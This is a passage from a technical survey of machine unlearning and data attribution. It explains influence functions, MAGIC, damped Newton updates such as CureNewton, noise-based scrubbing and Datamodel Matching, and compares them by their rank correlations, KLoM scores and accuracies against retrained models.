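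Models trained with the same seed had the same starting weights and batch order. Li and colleagues deleted the chosen sequence from its batch, leaving seven sequences instead of eight, so that the later batches did not shift. They measured the change in loss on 487 held-out passages and averaged it over the seeds.

LoRIF stores compressed gradients so that it can answer queries quickly. Its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.397 with the measured effects (95% interval 0.385 to 0.408), compared with 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier compression method. If the effects are roughly normally distributed, a method with a correlation of 0.4 puts about 64% of pairs of sequences in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Some seed noise probably remained, so the true agreement may be somewhat higher. On the other hand, each sequence made up about a thousandth of the training data, a much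 larger share than a document has in an ordinary training set.

Compression accounts for only part of the error. In a separate test that removed half of a much larger Wikipedia corpus at a time, LoRIF scored up to 0.34. EK-FAC, which uses uncompressed gradients, scored 0.39 but took 20 hours to answer the queries, compared with about five minutes for LoRIF. Comparing compressed gradients without correcting for curvature scored only 0.06.

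### Do the top-ranked examples contain the relevant information?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the examples with the highest influence scores contain what the model learned from them. They chose four grammatical patterns, including reflexive pronouns ("the boy hurt himself") and words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation. They also chose facts that link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland.

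For each pattern or fact, the researchers removed the matching sentences from the training text and trained GPT-2-type models with and without them. The models for the grammatical patterns saw between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, which suggests the full model had learned them from the removed sentences. In the largest models, filtering reduced accuracy on the negation-dependent words from 86% to 54%, close to chance.

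They ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version of a test item than the incorrect one. In the largest grammar models and the two fact models, the best influence method for each pattern gave these results for the ten top-ranked sentences:

- For "there" sentences, such as "There are few cars", up to 86% contained the target pattern.
- For questions with words such as "which", and for negation-dependent words, the figure was at most 51%.
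- For reflexive pronouns it was 30%, although BM25, a standard search method based on shared words, reached 100%.
- For facts it was at most 35%.

Many of the remaining sentences were loosely relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, the top-ranked sentences were often only weakly related. With a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities in the fact, while 66% mentioned just one.

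Filtering out the matching sentences also had little effect on factual accuracy, which fell from 20.5% to 17.3% on the facts that Wikipedia supported. Models can apparently get many of these answers right from other text. An influence ranking may therefore help find candidates for a forget set, but it does not reliably find every sentence that belongs there. Sindlinger and colleagues used a single seed, so some of the differences between patterns may be noise.

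### Differentiating through the whole training run

The methods so far use only the final weights. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, instead calculate how the entire training run would respond to a small change in an example's weight in the loss. Suppose training uses plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ and batches of $B$ examples, and $H_s$ is the Hessian of the batch loss at step $s$. If example $z$ appears only at step $t$ of $T$, the predicted change in an output $f$ from removing it is

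$$\frac{\eta}{B}\,\nabla f(\theta_T)^{\top}\,(I - \eta H_{T-1})\cdots(I - \eta H_{t+1})\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t; z).$$

The two gradients play the same roles as in the influence formula, except that the example's gradient is taken at the step when the model trained on it. The brackets replace the inverse Hessian, and each one accounts for how one later step shrinks or amplifies the difference the example made. If the example appears several times, its contributions add up.

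The ordinary influence function is a special case. With a constant gradient and a constant curvature $h$, the contributions of a long series of steps add up to

$$\eta\left[1 + (1-\eta h) + (1-\eta h)^2 + \dots\right] = \frac{1}{h},$$

which is the inverse Hessian of a model with one weight. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a much more general version of this link for long training runs, under assumptions that do not require a convex loss.

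MAGIC scores every training example in one backward pass through training, which avoids a separate calculation for each example. It starts from the gradient of the output with respect to the final weights and reloads the training steps in reverse order. At each step, it computes how strongly each example in that batch affected the output, then how strongly the output depended on the weights before the step. The calculation follows the actual optimiser, even when that is more complicated than plain gradient descent.

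Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of 1% of the training data and retraining. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, MAGIC's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.96 with the losses after retraining on 50 test images, while the best earlier methods reached 0.25. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, on about 300,000 instruction examples using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. MAGIC's correlation with the true losses on 32 exam questions was 0.97, and earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also got the sizes of the losses nearly right, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude.

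### The conditions behind these numbers

The correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 depend on a fixed seed and data order. Ilyas and Engstrom predict how one specific model would have turned out if the same training run had left out some examples. The earlier methods are designed to predict the average over seeds, and even a perfect prediction of that average would not match a single run exactly. This difference explains part of the gap between 0.96 and 0.25. Averaging MAGIC's scores over several seeds would give predictions for the average model, but it would take several times as much compute.

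Training must also be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the change in the output. Many standard training recipes are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. It is simpler to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then cannot account for data from those early steps.

Even an exact derivative can mispredict the effect of removing an example. In the model with two weights, after long enough training, small changes in the second example's weight barely affect $\theta_2$, because the model still fits the example perfectly. With a step size of 0.1 and 100 steps, the derivative predicts that removing the example lowers $\theta_2$ by about 0.0003, but the true change is almost 1.

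MAGIC requires access to the original training run, including its starting state, settings and the contents of every batch, or enough information to reproduce them. Someone who has only the finished weights cannot use it.

MAGIC requires a separate backward pass for each test query, and each pass takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single forget set, retraining once without that data would take less compute. MAGIC becomes worthwhile when someone wants predictions for many forget sets, because the same scores can be reused for all of them. The predicted outputs can also serve as fine-tuning targets, but that requires predictions for many queries.

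### Lower costs, and new limits

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed per query. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can measure any weighted combination of queries with no more computation than a single query takes. With 20 passes for 1,000 queries, for example, they choose 20 combinations intended to capture as much of the influence as possible. They then estimate each query's scores from these measurements and one additional forward calculation per pass.

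Estimating influence from measurements works best when the queries depend on similar patterns in the training data. If the measurements capture half of the squared length of a query's vector of scores, the expected correlation with retraining is at most about 0.71. On a CIFAR-10 classifier and a language model with 92 million weights, the two proposed methods outperformed existing alternatives at the same budget.

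The predictions also depend strongly on the training recipe. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined formulas that assume plain gradient descent, although developers train most modern networks with AdamW. This optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each weight's step separately, so removing an example also alters later steps through the averages.

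Deng and colleagues tested their predictions by removing an example from a single training step and running the rest of the training again. At the lowest learning rates (step sizes) they tried, correcting for the AdamW optimizer raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2, and from 0.33 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. At the highest learning rates, the correlation with this correction was only 0.28 for Llama and 0.09 for a small image classifier. Each step adds an error that grows with the learning rate, and these errors accumulate until the end of training.

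Long training runs also cause numerical problems. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to a language model with 86 million weights, trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. The numbers in the calculation grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards through training. Over 30,518 steps, they grew by a factor of more than $10^{50}$, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the growth kept the scores finite, but their correlations with the results of retraining were 0.22 and 0.17 on two seeds, statistically indistinguishable from chance.

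The method worked well over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues tested it on four 100-step stretches in a larger model, with 152 million weights. They removed random subsets of the training data, retrained from the same saved checkpoint, and found median correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 between the predicted and actual effects.

However, the rankings of individual blocks of text were specific to the run. When the researchers changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, the new ranking of the same blocks had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. Broader patterns were more stable, such as which types of arithmetic text contained the most influential blocks. A score can therefore be accurate for one run but almost useless for identifying which examples matter in another. This seriously limits the use of such scores in unlearning, which aims to match the distribution of retrained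 models.

### Why group effects are not sums of single effects

Influence methods usually predict the effect of removing a group by adding up the scores of its members. Suppose two documents contain the same phone number and either one is enough for the model to memorise it. Removing only one has no effect, so the two effects sum to zero, but removing both prevents the model from memorising the number. If memorisation instead requires both documents, removing either one has the full effect, and the sum is twice the effect of removing both.

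A second-order expansion shows what the sum leaves out. For a forget set $F$,

$$\text{change in output} \approx -\sum_{i \in F} a_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in F}\sum_{j \in F} b_{ij},$$

where $a_i$ is how fast the output changes as example $i$ gains weight, and $b_{ij}$ is how much that rate depends on the weight of example $j$. Adding up influence scores keeps only the first sum. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of examples. One percent of CIFAR-10's training set is 500 images, which form 124,750 pairs. For random images, many of the pair terms may cancel. For related examples, such as copies of a document or one person's photographs, they are more likely to point the same way and accumulate.

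MAGIC's predictions get worse as the share of training data removed rises from 1% to 20%, which Ilyas and Engstrom attribute to the curvature that the estimate leaves out. Bae and colleagues also saw the error of the straight-line approximation rise sharply as they removed more examples, while the gap between retraining from scratch and retraining from the existing weights grew. Most of these tests remove random examples, so a high score does not guarantee good predictions for a forget set of closely related examples.

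In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, worked examples were common among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks of text, and their scores averaged close to zero. Adding up these scores would suggest that removing all the worked examples has little effect. But when the researchers removed them and continued training from a checkpoint, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same number of random blocks instead. Part of the difference may come from formatting, because the worked examples had the same layout as the test problems.

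## Changing the weights by a step computed from influence

The influence function estimates how much each weight would change if chosen examples were removed from the training data, so the most direct way to unlearn those examples is to add the estimated changes to the trained network's weights. This requires a more accurate estimate than ranking training examples by influence does. If every influence score is ten times too large, the ranking stays the same, but a weight change ten times too large can ruin the model.

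### First- and second-order updates

Warnecke and colleagues propose two updates. Both start from the trained weights $\hat\theta$, the affected examples $Z$ and their corrected copies $\tilde Z$. The first-order update uses only gradients:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta - \tau\Big[\sum_{\tilde z \in \tilde Z}\nabla\ell(\hat\theta;\tilde z) - \sum_{z \in Z}\nabla\ell(\hat\theta;z)\Big].$$

When data is deleted outright, there are no corrected copies, so the update becomes one step of gradient ascent on the forget set. It needs no stored data apart from the model, and it is fast because it uses only the affected examples. But the formula does not determine the rate $\tau$, so the developer has to try several values and test each result for traces of the unwanted data.

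The second-order update replaces $\tau$ with the inverse Hessian:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta - \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\Big[\sum_{\tilde z \in \tilde Z}\nabla\ell(\hat\theta;\tilde z) - \sum_{z \in Z}\nabla\ell(\hat\theta;z)\Big].$$

This step is the influence estimate itself, so the developer doesn't have to choose its length. For a model with a few thousand weights, the developer can compute the inverse Hessian once and store it. For networks, Warnecke and colleagues iteratively approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient, which requires access to other training examples when the deletion request arrives.

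They tested both updates on a text generator with 3.3 million weights, trained on *Alice in Wonderland* with an invented telephone number inserted many times. To remove the number, they replaced its digits with phrases from the book. They measured success by exposure, which is $\log_2(N/r)$ when the number is the $r$-th most likely of $N$ possible digit strings. Average exposure was between 43 and 109 before unlearning, depending on the number's length. Fine-tuning on the corrected text left it between 31 and 57, while both updates reduced it below 0.001. The second-order update was 28 times faster than retraining, and the first-order update about a thousand times faster.

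These results show that an attacker could no longer extract the number, but not that the model matched a retrained one. An exposure below 0.001 makes the number less likely than 99.9% of the alternatives. A model that had never seen it would usually rank it somewhere in the middle, with an exposure of around 1. Warnecke and colleagues also tried three replacement phrases for each number and reported the one with the lowest exposure, which favours exposures lower than a retrained model's.

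The updates did less well at repairing an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with some labels swapped between classes. Warnecke and colleagues changed only the fully connected layers at the end of the network and applied the corrections in batches of 512. With 2,500 wrong labels, both updates brought accuracy close to its original level, but so did ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected labels. With 10,000 wrong labels, none of the three methods repaired the model adequately.

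### Adding noise where the retain set does not need precision

Even a good Newton step will miss the retrained weights by some amount, and that difference may reveal something about the forget set. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, hide it with random noise. With $L_R$ for the loss on the retain set and $H_R$ for its Hessian, their update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta - H_R^{-1}\nabla L_R(\hat\theta) + \text{noise}.$$

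At a minimum of the full loss, the gradients on the retained data and the forget set cancel, so a developer who saved the full Hessian after training can compute this step from the forget set alone.

The amount of noise differs by direction. Take a direction in which the retained loss has curvature $b$ and the Newton step misses by a random error of variance $\sigma^2$. Noise of variance $s$ raises the retained loss by $\frac{1}{2}bs$ on average. It also limits the information that the error can reveal to about $\sigma^2/(2s)$. If $c$ is the importance of forgetting relative to accuracy, the best $s$ minimises

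$$\frac{1}{2}\,b\,s + c\,\frac{\sigma^2}{2s}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad s = \sigma\sqrt{c/b}.$$

Flat directions get more noise because noise does less harm there. If one direction has a ten-thousandth of the curvature of another, its noise is typically ten times as large. Golatkar and colleagues illustrate this with two digit classifiers trained from the same seed, one with 5s and one without. Some image filters specialised in 5s and differed between the two networks, while others were identical. The noise destroys the specialised filters, which contribute little to recognising the other digits.

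On a small logistic regression, the full method made the distributions of edited and retrained models overlap almost perfectly. For deep networks, Golatkar and colleagues approximated the curvature for each weight by its Fisher importance, the average squared gradient over the retain set. This approximation was too crude for a Newton step, so they dropped the step and kept only the noise, scaled in proportion to each weight's Fisher importance to the power −1/4. The resulting formula doesn't contain the forgotten examples. The noise-only method works only if the original and retrained weights are close, which is more likely when both models start from the same pretrained network, as they did in these experiments.

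The noise reduced accuracy. After Golatkar and colleagues scrubbed 100 images of one class from a CIFAR-10 classifier, its error on those images was 23.3%, fairly close to the retrained model's 19.3%. But its error on the retained images rose from 0% to 8.0%, and its test error was 19.8%, compared with 14.6% after retraining. On a dataset of celebrity faces, the error on the forgotten images was too low, at 8.0% compared with 15.3% after retraining. The method also gives an upper bound on the information left in the weights, but for the 100 CIFAR-10 images this bound was about 48,000 bits, far too loose to show that the information had been removed.

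### Replaying an example's effect through training

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, avoid the inverse Hessian by following the original training run. They estimate how far the weights would have drifted from their actual path if the run had skipped example $z$. The drift $\Delta$ starts at zero, and at each training step $s$ it changes to

$$\Delta_{s+1} = (I - \eta_s H_s)\,\Delta_s + \frac{\eta_s}{B_s}\nabla\ell(\theta_s;z),$$

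where $\eta_s$ is the step size, $B_s$ the batch size and $H_s$ the Hessian of the batch loss. The last term applies only when the batch contains $z$. Each update needs only a Hessian-vector product. At the end of training, the developer adds $\Delta$ to the weights.

MAGIC uses the same first-order approximation but works backwards from one output. An edit requires a shift for every weight, which can be computed by working forwards from one training example.

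The preparation needs the weights from every training step, the step sizes and the contents of each batch. Afterwards the developer can discard these and keep one vector per training example, with one number per weight. Deleting any group of examples then only requires adding their vectors. For ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 11 million weights, and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the vectors would fill about 2.2 terabytes. The vectors also depend on the training data and could leak private information, so Qiao and colleagues suggest that users keep their own vectors and hand them over with a deletion request.

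They tested the method on a digit classifier with 21,840 weights. When they removed 30% of the training data, the predicted changes in loss on the forget set had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the changes after retraining from the same starting weights. In another test, they deleted 20% of the data, one example at a time. The method's test accuracy ended 2.25 points below that of retraining, compared with 10.25 points below for the Newton step and 11 for the influence function. However, adding up the vectors ignores interactions between forgotten examples. The drift can also grow out of control over a long training run, as it did when Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC to a language model.

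### Why the inverse Hessian produces huge steps

The Newton step divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature, so it is very long in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Trained networks have many such directions. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (Thakur, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest curvature for a CIFAR-10 classifier was about 19 trillion times the smallest.

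In a model with two weights, the retained loss might have curvature 1 along the first and 0.0001 along the second. If removing the forget set leaves a gradient of magnitude 0.01 for each weight, the Newton step moves the first weight by 0.01 and the second by 100.

The step of 100 is correct only if the curvature stays at 0.0001 all the way. Suppose instead that the loss gets steeper further out, so that after moving the second weight by $x$ the slope is

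$$-0.01 + 0.0001x + x^3.$$

The slope reaches zero at about $x = 0.215$, which is the correct shift. At $x = 100$, the retained loss is about 25 million higher than at the start.

With damping $\lambda$, the steps become:

| Damping $\lambda$ | Shift in first weight (correct: 0.01) | Shift in second weight (correct: 0.215) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.0100 | 9.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.0091 | 0.10 |
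| 10 | 0.0009 | 0.0010 |

Light damping still leaves a step that damages the network. With heavy damping, the two shifts are nearly equal and the update is close to gradient ascent on the forget set with rate $1/\lambda$. The update then no longer reflects which directions the weights can move in with little effect on the fit to the retained data.

A damping of about 0.046 would give nearly the right shift for both weights, but the best value depends on the forget set. If the pull were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the correct shift in the second weight would be about 0.100, and the best damping about 0.010. A developer without a retrained model for comparison can't directly determine the right value.

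### Damping that grows with the step

Bui, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks*, propose a method called CureNewton that chooses the damping automatically. It adds a cubic penalty to the quadratic approximation of the retained loss and minimises

$$\nabla L_R^{\top}\Delta + \frac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H_R\Delta + \frac{K}{3}\lVert\Delta\rVert^3,$$

where $\Delta$ is the shift in the weights and $K$ reflects how fast the curvature can change. The solution is a damped Newton step whose damping is $K$ times the length of the step itself:

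$$\Delta = -\big(H_R + K\lVert\Delta\rVert I\big)^{-1}\nabla L_R .$$

Since $\Delta$ appears on both sides of the equation, the algorithm searches for a damping value that matches the length of the step it produces. It also keeps the damping high enough to make every curvature positive.

In the two-weight example with $K = 1$, the damping settles at about 0.10 and the second weight moves by 0.10, roughly half the correct distance. With the smaller pull of 0.001, the damping falls to about 0.032, which is a change in the right direction. The method errs toward steps that are too small, and its result still depends on $K$.

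Bui and colleagues tested it on a clothing-image classifier with 20,728 weights, few enough to compute the full Hessian. They deleted a random 80% of the training data and compared the results with retraining. One alternative they tried was the pseudoinverse, which inverts the nonzero curvatures and leaves the weights unchanged in directions with zero curvature.

| Model | Accuracy on forget set (%) | Accuracy on retain set (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Length of step |
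|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.85 | 88.89 | 87.84 | – |
| Retrained | 85.43 | 87.40 | 84.88 | – |
| Newton, pseudoinverse | 9.74 | 9.83 | 9.48 | 3,709 |
| Newton, damping 0.001 | 8.47 | 8.77 | 8.88 | 839 |
| CureNewton | 86.07 | 86.38 | 85.19 | 0.36 |
| Gradient ascent | 84.69 | 84.65 | 83.84 | – |

After either ordinary Newton step, the classifier did no better than guessing among ten classes, while CureNewton kept it working. Heavier damping might have prevented this failure in the damped version, but Bui and colleagues report results only for the default value.

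It is less clear that CureNewton removed the influence of the forget set. Gradient ascent came almost as close to the retrained model's accuracy on that set. A finer measure is how far a model's predictions on the forget set diverge from the retrained model's, where 0 is a perfect match. The original model scored 0.001 before any unlearning, and CureNewton scored 0.002. Deleting a whole class was a more revealing test, in which accuracy on that class fell from 85.95% to 1.37%, compared with 0% after retraining. Accuracy on the other classes stayed within three percentage points of the retrained model's.

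CureNewton took 6,355 seconds on this small network, about a hundred times as long as retraining. A stochastic version, which estimates the curvature from small batches, took 36 seconds, compared with 61 for retraining, and gave similar accuracy. Bui and colleagues also used the stochastic version on larger models, deleting a class in several stages from ResNet-18 and from a news classifier built on Llama 2, a Meta language model with 7 billion weights. Each stage took 85 seconds on the news classifier, compared with 4,792 for retraining.

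After the last stage, the edited models still classified 16% to 17% of the deleted class correctly, while the retrained models got none right. SCRUB, which trains a model to keep its old predictions on the retain set and depart from them on the forget set, reduced that accuracy to 10% for the news classifier and 0% for ResNet-18. It was slower than the stochastic version for both models, and for the news classifier it was also slower than retraining.

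### Shortcuts that avoid repeated Hessian calculations

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation*, leave out the Hessian altogether. They reason that adding an example with the opposite gradient would cancel the effect of a forgotten one. In the influence formula, however, the shift from adding an example also contains the inverse Hessian. Their algorithm replaces it with a fixed rate $\eta$:

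$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta - \eta\Big[\sum_{z \in R}\nabla\ell(\hat\theta;z) - \sum_{z \in F}\nabla\ell(\hat\theta;z)\Big],$$

where $R$ is the retain set and $F$ the forget set. The first sum is meant to protect accuracy on the retained data. But at an exact minimum of the training loss, the two sums are equal and opposite, so the first merely doubles the step of gradient ascent on the forget set. The protection can therefore help only if training stopped short of a minimum. The method stores nothing extra, but it requires the developer to train the original model with a penalty on large gradients.

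Liu and colleagues compared this method with retraining and four other unlearning methods after deleting a random 5% of the training images. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this method's test accuracy was within half a point of retraining's, and it took 19 seconds, compared with 424 for retraining and 3,078 for Golatkar and colleagues' Fisher method. Liu and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether an example was in its training data. The attack's success rate on the deleted images differed between the edited and retrained models by 20 points for CIFAR-10 and 3 points for a dataset of house numbers.

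Thakur and colleagues reduce the cost of deleting several similar examples. They compute a damped influence step for the first example and store it. For the next example, they reuse the stored step, multiplied by

$$\frac{1+\alpha}{1-s},$$

where $\alpha$ is the correlation between the two examples' input features and $s$ is the first example's influence on its own loss. On a house-price model, each further deletion took 2 milliseconds, 82 times faster than a new influence calculation.

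But the multiplier is too large, because its derivation estimates how the second example's gradient changes from the curvature of the whole training loss instead of that example's own loss. For an exact copy of the first example, $\alpha$ is 1 and the method adds the stored step at least two more times, while the influence function would add it only once. Even with no correlation, the method adds the full stored step again.

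Their main score for forgetting measures closeness to the ordinary influence update, so it does not show whether either update matches retraining. A separate test on CIFAR-10 compared accuracies with those of a retrained model. The method scored 0.950 out of 1, ahead of two competitors at 0.920 and 0.715. But a membership inference attack succeeded more often against it than against the competitors, with a score of 0.660 compared with 0.590 and 0.489.

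### Changing the images instead of the weights

One can apply an influence step indirectly by altering training images so that a little further training on them moves the weights in the estimated direction. Wu and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with Deep Perturbation Learning, a method that other researchers had designed to improve ordinary training. The method first estimates the inverse Hessian times the forget set's gradient. It then calculates how each pixel affects an image's gradient, and adjusts the pixels to bring the next training update closer to the estimated shift.

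Before running the comparison, Wu and colleagues found two errors in the public code. It calculated the pixel changes on randomly cropped, flipped and rescaled images but added them to the original images, so the changes were applied to the wrong pixels. The method was also supposed to adjust the labels, but the adjustments were too small to represent in 32-bit arithmetic, so the labels never changed. They corrected the image calculation and tested that version.

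They again deleted 5,000 random images from CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 as the classifier. For each of three seeds, they retrained a reference model with the same seed and judged the method by criteria fixed in advance. It failed as a direct deletion method on all three. In the most favourable run on the first seed, the edited model still labelled 100% of the forget set correctly, compared with 94.58% for the retrained model. Its average difference from the retrained model, over accuracies and a membership statistic, was 4.37 points, compared with 1.75 for SalUn, which restricts further training to the weights most sensitive to the forget set. On all three seeds, training with the altered images gave almost the same average difference as the same training without any alterations.

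Despite this failure, an accurately computed influence step might still work, because the solver for the inverse Hessian was far from converged. After 80 rounds, its remaining error was 98% of the size of the original gradient. The pixel changes computed after 20 and after 80 rounds also pointed in largely different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.22. The experiments cover only random deletion, so the method might perform differently for removing a whole class or a set of unusual examples.

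## Fine-tuning a model towards the outputs retraining would give

A weight edit computed from influence estimates has to get the shift right for every weight at once. Another method uses the estimates to predict what a retrained model would output on certain examples, then trains the existing model to produce those outputs. The estimates supply only the targets, and ordinary gradient descent finds the weights.

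### The missing-targets problem

Most unlearning methods that fine-tune a network use gradient ascent to raise the loss on the forget set, often while training on retained data to limit the damage. The loss on a forgotten example should rise only to the value it would have in a retrained model, but a developer who hasn't retrained the model doesn't know that value. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call this the missing-targets problem.

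Different examples reach the outputs a retrained model would give at different times, so stopping early doesn't match retraining on all of them. When Georgiev and colleagues applied the unlearning method SCRUB to a CIFAR-10 classifier, the outputs for many forgotten images came close to those of retrained models and then moved past them, while the outputs for other images were still approaching. The loss on some examples should hardly rise at all, such as an image with a near-copy in the retain set. Retraining can also raise the loss on retained images that resemble the forgotten ones.

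Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, tried gradient ascent with many combinations of learning rate and duration, alone and combined with training on retained data. Most runs either barely changed the outputs on the forget set or broke the classifier. With a forget set of only ten random images, some runs seemed to succeed, but identifying them required comparing them with retrained models. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues attribute the failures to the similarity between the forget and retain sets, since raising the loss on some pictures of dogs also raises it on others. They also show that in some logistic regressions, combining ascent and descent produces weights farther from the retrained weights than the original weights were.

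### Matching the outputs of a real retrained model

Georgiev and colleagues first tested whether targets would solve the problem if a developer had them. In this experiment, called oracle matching, they recorded a retrained model's outputs on the forget set $F$ and on a random sample $R'$ of the retain set. They then fine-tuned the original model to minimise

$$\sum_{x \in F \cup R'} \lVert f_x(\theta) - f_x(\theta_{\text{retrained}})\rVert^2,$$

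where $f_x(\theta)$ is the list of class scores that the model gives example $x$. Moving past a target raises this loss, so training for too long does little harm.

Fine-tuning towards targets also helps where the influence function fails completely. In the earlier model with two weights, using the retrained model's output as the target for the second example moves $\theta_2$ from 1 to 0, its value after retraining.

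On CIFAR-10 and Living-17, a subset of ImageNet, oracle matching brought a model's outputs close to those of retrained models with less than 5% of the compute of full retraining. Training from scratch took more than 60% of that full retraining compute to match the outputs equally well on the forget set. With a retain sample of about 4% of the training data, the outputs also matched on most of the other retained images.

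The fine-tuning data has to include the examples to forget. Georgiev and colleagues show this with a linear regression that has 400 weights, 100 training examples and five examples to forget. Less than 0.01% of the required change in the weights lay in directions that the retained examples span, so matching outputs on the retained examples alone made almost no progress.

Ordinary gradient descent on the retained data moves the weights in the remaining directions only through the penalty on large weights. With step size $\eta$ and penalty strength $\lambda$, each step closes a fraction $2\eta\lambda$ of the gap. For oracle matching, the fraction is initially about $2\eta \times 300$, because a forgotten example has a squared length of about 300 in those directions. Oracle matching was much faster with $\lambda = 4$, while gradient descent was slightly faster with $\lambda = 400$, as this estimate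 suggests. But when each step used only a small batch, oracle matching was faster in both cases.

### Datamodel Matching

Datamodel Matching replaces the real retrained outputs with predictions from data attribution:

1. **Fit the predictors.** Train many models on random halves of the training data and record their outputs. For each output of interest, fit a linear formula, called a datamodel, that predicts the output from which examples were in the training set. Each training example $i$ gets a coefficient $\beta_i(x)$, its estimated contribution to the output on $x$.
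2. **Subtract the forget set.** Start from the existing model's output and subtract the coefficients of the forgotten examples:

$$h(x) = f_x(\theta) - \sum_{i \in F} \beta_i(x).$$

3. **Fine-tune.** Train the existing model to output $h(x)$ on the forget set and a small sample of the retain set, with the same squared loss as in oracle matching.

Suppose the forget set consists of two similar photographs of a dog, A and B, and an unrelated photograph, C. The targets for the "dog" score on three images might be:

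| Image | Current score | Coefficients of A, B and C | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (forgotten) | 9.0 | 2.5, 1.2, −0.1 | 5.4 |
| A retained photo of a similar dog | 8.0 | 0.6, 0.5, 0 | 6.9 |
| A retained photo of a different dog | 7.0 | 0, 0, 0 | 7.0 |

Fine-tuning lowers the score for A by 3.6, lowers the similar dog's score slightly and keeps the third score where it is.

Fitting the coefficients on random halves of the data also helps with examples that can replace each other. In the earlier example, two documents contain the same phone number, and either one is enough for the model to memorise it. Models trained with the first document always produce the number, and models trained without it produce the number half the time, when their half of the data contains the second document. Each document's coefficient is therefore 0.5. Subtracting both coefficients correctly predicts that the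 number disappears, which the sum of the leave-one-out effects does not. But if only one document is removed, the datamodel wrongly predicts that the model will produce the number half the time.

The subtraction shifts the output by the same amount for every random seed, so it can't reproduce the effect of removing an example when this mainly changes how much the outputs vary between runs.

Developers can also use the predicted outputs directly, without changing the weights. But they would then have to keep the original model, which a privacy request may not allow, and fit a new datamodel for every new input.

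### Measuring the match with KLoM

To judge these methods, Georgiev and colleagues introduced KLoM (KL divergence of margins). A classifier's margin on an example measures how strongly it favours the correct class over the others. They train 100 models on the retain set. They also train 100 models on all the data and apply the unlearning method to each. For each example $x$, they sort the margins from each group into 20 bins and compute

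$$\text{KLoM}(x) = \sum_b P_b \ln\frac{P_b}{Q_b},$$

where $P_b$ is the share of retrained models in bin $b$ and $Q_b$ the share of unlearned models. If the retrained models split evenly between two bins and the unlearned models split 90 to 10, the score is about 0.51. Identical histograms score 0. Empty bins get a tiny positive value to avoid division by zero, which caps the score at around 12.

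They compute the score separately for forgotten, retained and new images, and report the 95th percentile for each group because an average could obscure a few badly matched examples. A broken classifier scores badly, although it can pass a test that only checks whether a model treats forgotten and unseen images alike.

KLoM compares only the margins on the tested examples, so a low score doesn't show that the weights match, nor does it give a value of $\varepsilon$. With only 100 models per group, even two groups of retrained models would rarely score exactly 0. The score also depends on the number of models and bins. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) used 10 models and 10 bins, so its scores aren't comparable with those of Georgiev and colleagues.

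### How close the predicted targets come

Georgiev and colleagues used nine forget sets from CIFAR-10, with 10 to 500 images each, and three from Living-17. Some sets were random, while others were groups of related images, such as dogs facing the same way. They tuned gradient ascent, SCRUB and the other competing methods separately for each forget set.

Even so, Datamodel Matching clearly had better KLoM scores than these methods, which often did worse overall than leaving the model unchanged. Fine-tuning towards predicted outputs worked nearly as well as using real retrained outputs. The remaining mismatch was largest for a minority of retained images, probably because fine-tuning undid some of the original model's overfitting to them.

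These are the test accuracies (%) on CIFAR-10, with the settings that gave each method its best KLoM score on the forget set:

| Forget set | Gradient ascent | SCRUB | Retraining | Datamodel Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 random images | 88.34 | 88.29 | 88.48 | 89.90 |
| 500 random images | 88.25 | 87.55 | 88.25 | 89.61 |
| 100 related images | 88.07 | 81.99 | 88.51 | 89.86 |
| 500 images from two related groups | 10.92 | 85.36 | 88.46 | 89.89 |

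For all nine forget sets, Datamodel Matching produced a classifier that was 0.9 to 1.5 points more accurate than the retrained model. The higher accuracy is useful in practice, but it is still a small departure from retraining. One possible reason for it is that the coefficients average over thousands of models, and averaging models often improves accuracy.

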